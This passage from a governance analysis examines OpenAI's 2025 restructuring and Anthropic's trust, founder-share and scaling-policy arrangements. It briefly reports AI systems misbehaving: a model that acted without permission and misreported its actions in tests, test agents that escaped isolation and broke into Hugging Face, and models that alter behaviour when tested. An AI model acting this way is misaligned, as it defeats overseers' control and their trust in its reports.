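The directors still had bargaining power because nobody could remove them. Before most of them resigned, they secured an independent investigation and kept Altman and Brockman off the new board at first. D'Angelo stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software firm Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished the investigation.

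People still disagree about how much the dismissal had to do with safety. OpenAI's summary of the review attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. But former directors, including Toner, later testified that they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Both accounts may be right, since directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

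### A plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who had been a member, left it. The committee could delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

Three months later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the company, while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise money. By the following spring, it stood to lose half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank if it did not restructure.

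The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and so could challenge the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had begun a review that October. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had seriously misunderstood its charitable focus and its plans.

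The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) also acknowledges that OpenAI made several changes because of those talks.

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets through which the nonprofit controlled OpenAI. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former employee, cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Such rights can protect a mission from shareholders, but they also protect the sitting directors, who may therefore have had their own reason to want them.

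### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Selling new shares to investors reduces the foundation's 26 per cent stake but does not affect this right. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, with no outside vote.

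OpenAI's nonprofit gave up managing the business but kept authority over safety, much as military officers leaving power may give up the presidency but keep the defence ministry. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On other matters, they can balance the two.

The table sets out the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware secured most of the same commitments.

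| Term | Who can use or enforce it | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The foundation's board | The foundation's board agrees, after giving California 21 days' notice of the charter amendment |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The attorneys general, by going to court | The company amends its charter with the foundation's written approval |
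| The safety committee can require precautions or stop a release | The committee | The foundation's board gives California advance notice, though a large cut could breach the agreement |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | The attorneys general | OpenAI and the attorneys general agree to drop it |
| The California agreement as a whole | The superior court in San Francisco | Both parties agree in writing to end it |

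OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement alone, which makes it stronger than a promise on the company's website. But advance notice does not give California a veto. If OpenAI wanted to sell control of the company, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the plan, with experts paid by the foundation, and then persuade OpenAI to change it or ask a judge to intervene. The foundation's board can also choose to give up its Class N shares.

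According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Blocking such a vote takes more than a third of the shares, so the foundation could not have done it alone with its October 2025 stake. To remove a director without the foundation's support, the other shareholders would have needed about 90 per cent of their own votes, including Microsoft's. The foundation would choose the replacement for any director they removed.

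The weakest point is the meaning of "safety and security". The September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers is not public, and neither is the contract that requires the company to get the committee's approval. So outsiders cannot tell whether a military contract, for example, counts as a safety decision or an ordinary business one. The arrangement resembles the case of Regina, the imaginary monarch who could avoid a limit on her power by interpreting it herself.

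### Which terms outsiders obtained

Not For Private Gain overstates what the attorneys general won when it says the agreements contain twenty concessions, because some terms recorded things OpenAI already did or had offered to do. In September 2025, OpenAI had said that the foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the mission would always guide safety decisions. The committee could already delay releases, and the California agreement describes the power to halt them as one the committee "has and will continue to have".

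The attorneys general made these arrangements harder to undo by keeping the committee inside the foundation and barring its chair from the company's board. The final rule on safety decisions is also stricter than OpenAI's public offer, which would have let directors be guided by the mission and still give some weight to profits. But by September OpenAI had been negotiating with both offices for months, so its offer may already have reflected their demands.

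Other terms are easier to credit to outsiders. The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and it included no annual public report and no requirement that most directors be independent. A lawyer in Jennings's office also called the adoption of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, one of the key concessions. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI did not put this promise in the company's legal charter, so Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that it binds the company.

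The foundation received its new shares in exchange for giving up the profit caps. Its previous stake was reportedly only about 2 per cent, but it was entitled to everything above the caps. In a hypothetical case where the caps took effect once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, total payouts of $500 billion would have given the foundation $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. Total payouts of $5 trillion would have given it just over $4 trillion under the old terms but $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

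So the foundation does better unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, which is the possibility the caps were designed for. OpenAI replies that the foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, but it has not disclosed how many shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant rewards the foundation for fast growth, which could make the foundation less willing to delay a model.

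### The same people on both boards

At first, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance. It also means that when the company needs the foundation's written approval, mostly the same people request and grant it. They have different legal duties in each role, and the California agreement requires annual training on the difference, but training does not replace review by people who aren't on the company's board.

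Summers resigned in November 2025. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, and the OpenAI Foundation said the two men would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. His appointment appears to meet the requirement about a month before the deadline. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, based on OpenAI's published list and the three appointments.

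Christiano is a stronger choice than the agreements called for, since they did not require expertise in AI safety. But he and Kolter have only two of the eleven votes. To remove a company director, they would have to persuade at least four colleagues, all of whom sit on the company's board themselves.

The foundation's directors also have few people to help them. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the foundation was still looking for an executive director. According to Not For Private Gain, it had hired staff to make grants, but there was no public sign that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the company. The foundation could ask the company for help at any time, because the company must supply the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree.

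### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a court order undoing the 2025 restructuring. At the trial in spring 2026, Altman argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The emails from 2017 support the lawyers' argument, but Musk's motives don't affect whether the directors fulfilled their duty to the charity.

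On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023 and announced that he would appeal.

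The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. It also showed how hard it is to challenge a gradual change in court. Fearon and Francois think governments can break their promises to an army in steps too small to justify a coup, and a donor has a similar problem. A donor who sues over the first step may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline to sue. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so they can still enforce their agreements.

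### What the safety committee has done

The trial also produced the best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. But nobody has published which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether executives had wanted to go ahead. If executives readily agreed each time, the committee has yet to show that it can prevail when they disagree.

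OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold a model came later, on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision, and Mint does not mention the board's committee. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a release for safety, but it does not show that the foundation could make them do so.

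The committee's role in OpenAI's worst security failure is also unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account relies largely on OpenAI's technical report. Staff had linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

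The committee's power to stop releases was little use here, because the harm came from models still being tested. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded changes earlier if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did. It later had the committee oversee the investigation.

### Two views of the foundation's control

OpenAI argues that the foundation has kept control and gained the money to pursue its mission. Taylor called the arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and the foundation initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. By September 2026, the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. The 2019 structure gave the board more authority, but the events of 2023 showed that it could not use that authority against everyone the company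 depended on. A narrower power that managers and investors accept might restrain OpenAI more in practice.

Critics think the foundation's control is mostly nominal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was one attempt, and it failed. Kolter's later testimony weakens Weissman's claim a little. But at the same trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, even though the foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

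The critics have the better argument about independence, because so many directors sit on both boards. The 2025 terms still have some value, though. Two elected officials stopped OpenAI's leaders from ending nonprofit control, which the leaders had publicly proposed and investors wanted. The terms have not yet been tested by a change of chief executive, since Altman has held the job throughout.

A stock market listing would put more pressure on the foundation. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he felt extremely good about the business. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, expects a listing in 2027.

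The company would need the foundation's written approval to give new shareholders a vote on appointing directors. Even without that approval, shareholders other than the foundation could gain more power to remove directors. If sales of new shares cut the foundation's stake from 26 to 15 per cent, removing a director would take about 78 per cent of the other shareholders' votes, instead of 90, and Microsoft might no longer be able to block the removal.

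## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and founders who keep a majority vote

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic separates its board from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. But in autumn 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its seven founders gained a majority of the votes on most other matters.

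### How the trust began

The founders had all worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic in 2021. They added the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the trust, traces the idea to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. As a purpose trust, it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

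Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote on new trustees. No outside body has a say in the choice either, which is also true of OpenAI's foundation but not of Carlsberg's.

Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By October 2026 Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chaired the trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that month that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. Other members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair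 description of those four members. Trustees can choose directors without knowing how to train a model, but they need to recognise when directors are getting a safety question wrong.

In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company promised it a majority within four years. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. This was well before the September 2027 deadline, but two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, so the trust's appointees did not yet control the board at that point.

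Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave its investors a way to end it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share would rise as the trust gained board seats. Such a rule is defensible, since otherwise nobody could correct a disastrous mistake by a group that chooses its own members. But it also left the trust most vulnerable to the investors it was supposed to resist. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic in 2024 for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

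### The founders add a share of their own

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. It later released all seven drafts. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares them and finds that the first gave the founders no special share. The trust elected most of the board, and the founders' votes came from the shares they owned.

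A later draft added a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, with five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any claim on profits? |
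|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the total vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
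| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

"General matters" include the election of the other three directors. Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent, so they can sell most of their own stock and still outvote everyone else. According to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or roughly an eighth of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has about 2 per cent.

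Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore decide. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need only two of the other five to form a majority.

If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are divided three to three. If other shareholders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes by the same margin as it would without them. Public investors decide important matters only when the founders are deadlocked.

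### Three decisions

The table shows how the structure would handle three decisions on which the founders, the trust and the investors might disagree. It combines the terms in the prospectus with ordinary Delaware company law.

| Decision | Who proposes it | Who votes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the chief executive | A director | The board | Four of the seven directors |
| Selling the company | The board, usually after an offer | The board, then shareholders | Four directors, or four founders |
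| Rewriting the trust's powers | Normally the board, but possibly not in this case | Founders and employees can together overrule the trust | Enough employees, and perhaps the trust's directors |

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit found the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. But the trust's four directors on the board can vote to dismiss him, and if they refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who will. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote does not count in either step, because shareholders do not vote on who runs the company day to day.

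After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at his company. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Israel had a point about the directors' duties, since Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests and OpenAI's did not have to. But Hadfield was right about the votes, and her answer matters more now that the trust elects a majority of the board.

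That majority is narrow, at four of seven seats. Business Standard reported in September that one seat was vacant. If it was one of the trust's, the trust's directors would have had only half the votes until the trustees filled it. Mowshowitz adds that one of the trust's seats has more complicated rules than the others, so the trustees may not be able to rely on it.

A dismissal might also be reversed. OpenAI's staff had to threaten a walkout to reverse one, but at Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting. The six remaining founders could presumably start that process the same week. It is less clear whether Amodei could join them. The plan reported in September made the founders' control depend on at least three of them keeping a minimum number of shares, which he could do after being dismissed. Financial Express describes a vote for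 each "continuing" founder, which might exclude him.

A buyer would have a harder time than a rebellious board. A merger needs the approval of the directors and then of a majority of the shareholders' votes, so the buyer must win over at least four directors and at least four founders. Bypassing the board by buying shares would not help, because even someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the votes. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could obstruct an unwanted takeover, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

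Public benefit corporations can also turn down the highest bid if a sale would harm their stated purpose. The trust can stop a sale through its four directors, but it is unclear whether the trust has a vote of its own. In 2023 Anthropic promised to notify the trust of certain major changes to the business, which gives it much less power than a veto would.

The rules for rewriting the trust's powers matter most, because they determine whether the other protections can last. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose any change to a company's charter and gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that would weaken that class. These rules would let the trust protect itself through both its directors and its Class T share. The investors' power to end the trust was an exception to these rules, and the founders' and employees' power to overrule the trust appears to be another.

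It remains unclear how large a vote this power requires, whether the board must propose the change first, and whether outside investors must also agree. If the founders need only a simple majority of the employees' votes and can bypass the board, the trust could lose a serious dispute within weeks. If they need nine tenths, the trust would be fairly safe as long as some of the staff supported it.

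The employees' votes are also spread unevenly, because, as Mowshowitz explains, they depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. People who have given away more of their stock gain less personally when its price rises, so they may care more about the mission than the average shareholder does, although they also work for the founders.

### The nominating committee and the staggered board

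Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, usually requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. It exempts "controlled companies", where one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee.

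So a trust designed to be independent of management has made it possible for a senior manager to help choose directors. The effect may be small, because the trustees decide who fills their four seats, and her influence should be greatest over the other three, which the founders control anyway. But trustees who meet occasionally and have other careers might rely on the company to suggest candidates, which would give the committee more influence.

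International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* says Anthropic plans to use the exemption only for this committee. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the company's lead independent director. A committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The founders' control has no expiry date and ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The whole process takes about eighteen months, but it may not begin for decades because the founders were mostly young when they started Anthropic.

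After that, the board will divide into three groups, each serving three years. Companies adopt such a staggered board to slow hostile takeovers. With seven seats, the groups would presumably have two, two and three directors. If public shareholders elected all seven, a hostile investor would have to win two annual elections in a row to gain a majority. As long as the trust elects four, that investor could win at most three seats.

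The staggered board is therefore mainly a precaution against losing the trust. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission gets the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The employees' votes will disappear along with the founders' share, so the current way of overruling the trust should too. It is unclear who could change the trust's powers then.

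### What the founders' vote protects

Anthropic told investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a warning in the prospectus that the company may make decisions that hurt its long-term as well as short-term financial interests. The newspaper contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds most of the power. Seven people who can outvote their chief executive are a better safeguard than one person, although these seven have worked closely together for years.

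The founders' vote does protect the trust from investors. Before the listing, investors could have abolished the trust if enough of them agreed. Now a supermajority of the general vote is impossible without the founders, so other shareholders who were impatient with a delayed model and wanted a more compliant board could not abolish the trust on their own.

The same vote helps the founders if they want to go ahead and the trust wants to stop them. Its holders include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to supervise. A safeguard against investors has therefore become a reserve power over the trust, and whether that proves to be a mistake will depend on which side is right in the first big dispute.

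To a public investor, who owns part of the company but can never outvote the seven founders, the founders' share resembles a reserved domain. By Valenzuela's test it is closer to an independent central bank, because the founders got it without threatening anyone. Anthropic asked its shareholders for approval, and everyone who bought in November could read the terms first. The parallel with an army is stronger for the trustees, because they had most of the formal power in June, and by November the people they were meant to restrain had gained a way to override them.

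The founders might also change their minds. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave Amodei with shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

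The prospectus is less reassuring. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the company will not slow down alone. Amodei's promise and this plan could both be sincere, but they would conflict if a rival were about to release a stronger model.

Anthropic's cash might make the promise slightly easier to keep. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. That is a very large bill for a company that might need to hold back a product. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more, which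 together is over three times what it owes in the next year. It could probably afford to delay a model for some months, though not for several years.

### Objections and the listing

Large investors generally dislike founders' special voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds among others, holds that every share of common stock should have one vote. CII's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* explains that in 2025 it extended this policy to other arrangements that separate votes from ownership. The policy does not mention Anthropic, but both the founders' share and the trust's share plainly fail to meet it. The usual objection to such arrangements is that managers who cannot lose a vote have less reason to correct their mistakes, which applies as much to mistakes about safety as to mistakes about profits.

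According to a scholarly paper described in Fortune, on companies that appoint a guardian for their mission, Anthropic is a better model than OpenAI but has not resolved the tension between a guardian and investors. Fortune points out that investors have the power to end the trust. The founders' majority vote reduces that problem, but it came later and creates the one described above.

None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors nine days earlier. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors may have disliked the voting rules but bought anyway because revenue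 was growing so fast, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with equal voting rights.

The founders' share of the vote should be harder to challenge in court because it was set before public investors bought shares. Those investors cannot easily complain that Anthropic took away votes they never had. By contrast, The Legal 500 notes that shareholders are suing in Delaware over Cloudflare's attempt to add founder control years after it went public.

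As of early December 2026, there is no public case of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. It has appointed directors, and it advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, so it may have changed some plans in private. The creation of the founders' share was probably the best opportunity so far for a public disagreement. The board would normally have had to approve that change before shareholders voted on it, and the trust had been electing a majority of the directors since April. At least some of the trust's appointees therefore presumably agreed to give the founders a power they could use against the trust.

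## Safety rules that AI companies write and can change

The directors elected by Anthropic's trust also vote on changes to the company's main safety rules. Those rules are a frontier safety policy, a document in which an AI developer sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous. Twelve companies had published such policies by 2025. California and the European Union now require large developers to have one, but each company still writes its own.

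### How a safety policy works

A policy starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. If a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have a particular safeguard in place, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

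Somebody also has to judge the test results and decide whether the safeguard is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer do this, and the officer also interprets the policy. An amendment procedure sets out how the company can change any of these rules.

Whether the policy binds anyone depends on who makes the decisions and how the policy can be amended. A company with a strict threshold can still conclude that its model falls just below it, or it can move the threshold. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so even honest judges can get misleading results.

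### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

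Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power (adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that this power would have to grow another sixfold to reach the danger point. A model just under the threshold at one test should therefore still have been short of the danger point at the next.

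Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company said the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

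The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

The second version, which took effect in October 2024, made this exception much wider. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It no longer had to consult a government first, although it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the United States to regulate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they think many people still took the promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

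### Early tests of the policy

The first breaches of its safety policy that Anthropic reported were minor. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic 2026, change log). The next version of the policy allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three. Anthropic said the old timetable encouraged rushed, poorer tests. That is plausible, and a less open company might not have disclosed a three-day delay, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to lengthen the interval.

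A more important change came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to adopt level 3 safeguards for the first time. These included a security standard to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 14 May, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic activated the safeguards later that month.

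Anthropic argued that biological attacks were more likely to come from users tricking a model into answering than from an employee stealing it. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that protecting the model's weights from such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. Both explanations may be right, but Karnofsky's suggests the company fitted the standard to its timetable.

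Anthropic did put the rest of level 3 in place. Its staff had to build filters, run them on partners' systems and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, which made clear to many busy teams that the goal mattered. His account is the best evidence that a rule a company writes for itself can change what it does.

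### Anthropic drops the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It moved the most demanding safeguards for future models into a list of recommendations for the industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the level 3 safeguards it already had. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

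Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. On the last point, the research organisation RAND considered its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

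Karnofsky argues that the promise was distorting the tests. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements.

The timing gives some support to his worry. On 10 February Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that the possibility was getting harder to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in its new policy.

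Under the rules then in force, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the trust. The trust did not yet elect most of the directors, so it could advise against the change but could not stop it. Anthropic's announcement explained the reasons for the change at length but did not report what the trustees had advised.

### When Anthropic must still delay

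The new policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which the February text defined as one that could fit two years of AI progress into a single year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must delay until it matches their safety.

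Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and three are careful but one is reckless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its rivals are safe, so neither rule applies. This situation is probably more likely than either of the two the policy covers.

However, if comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's case for going ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The previous policy only required the company to share such decisions with them. The new requirement gives the trust a veto, which is the strongest limit in the document. The board could remove this requirement by consulting the trust, without needing its approval, though that is harder now that the trust elects most of the directors.

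Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. One revision, at the end of April, let the trust demand an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Another clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, which adds no constraint because a company can always choose to stop. The July revision also reduced access to the complete risk reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now it must show them to at least 200 employees.

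Anthropic also revised its definition of "highly capable" twice. Under the July version, a model does not count if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down equally. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to define precisely, and it is hard to measure what progress would have been without AI. But the definition also determines when the delay rules apply and when a heavily redacted report needs outside review, so the company can postpone all of these duties by changing it.

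### Two reactions to the change

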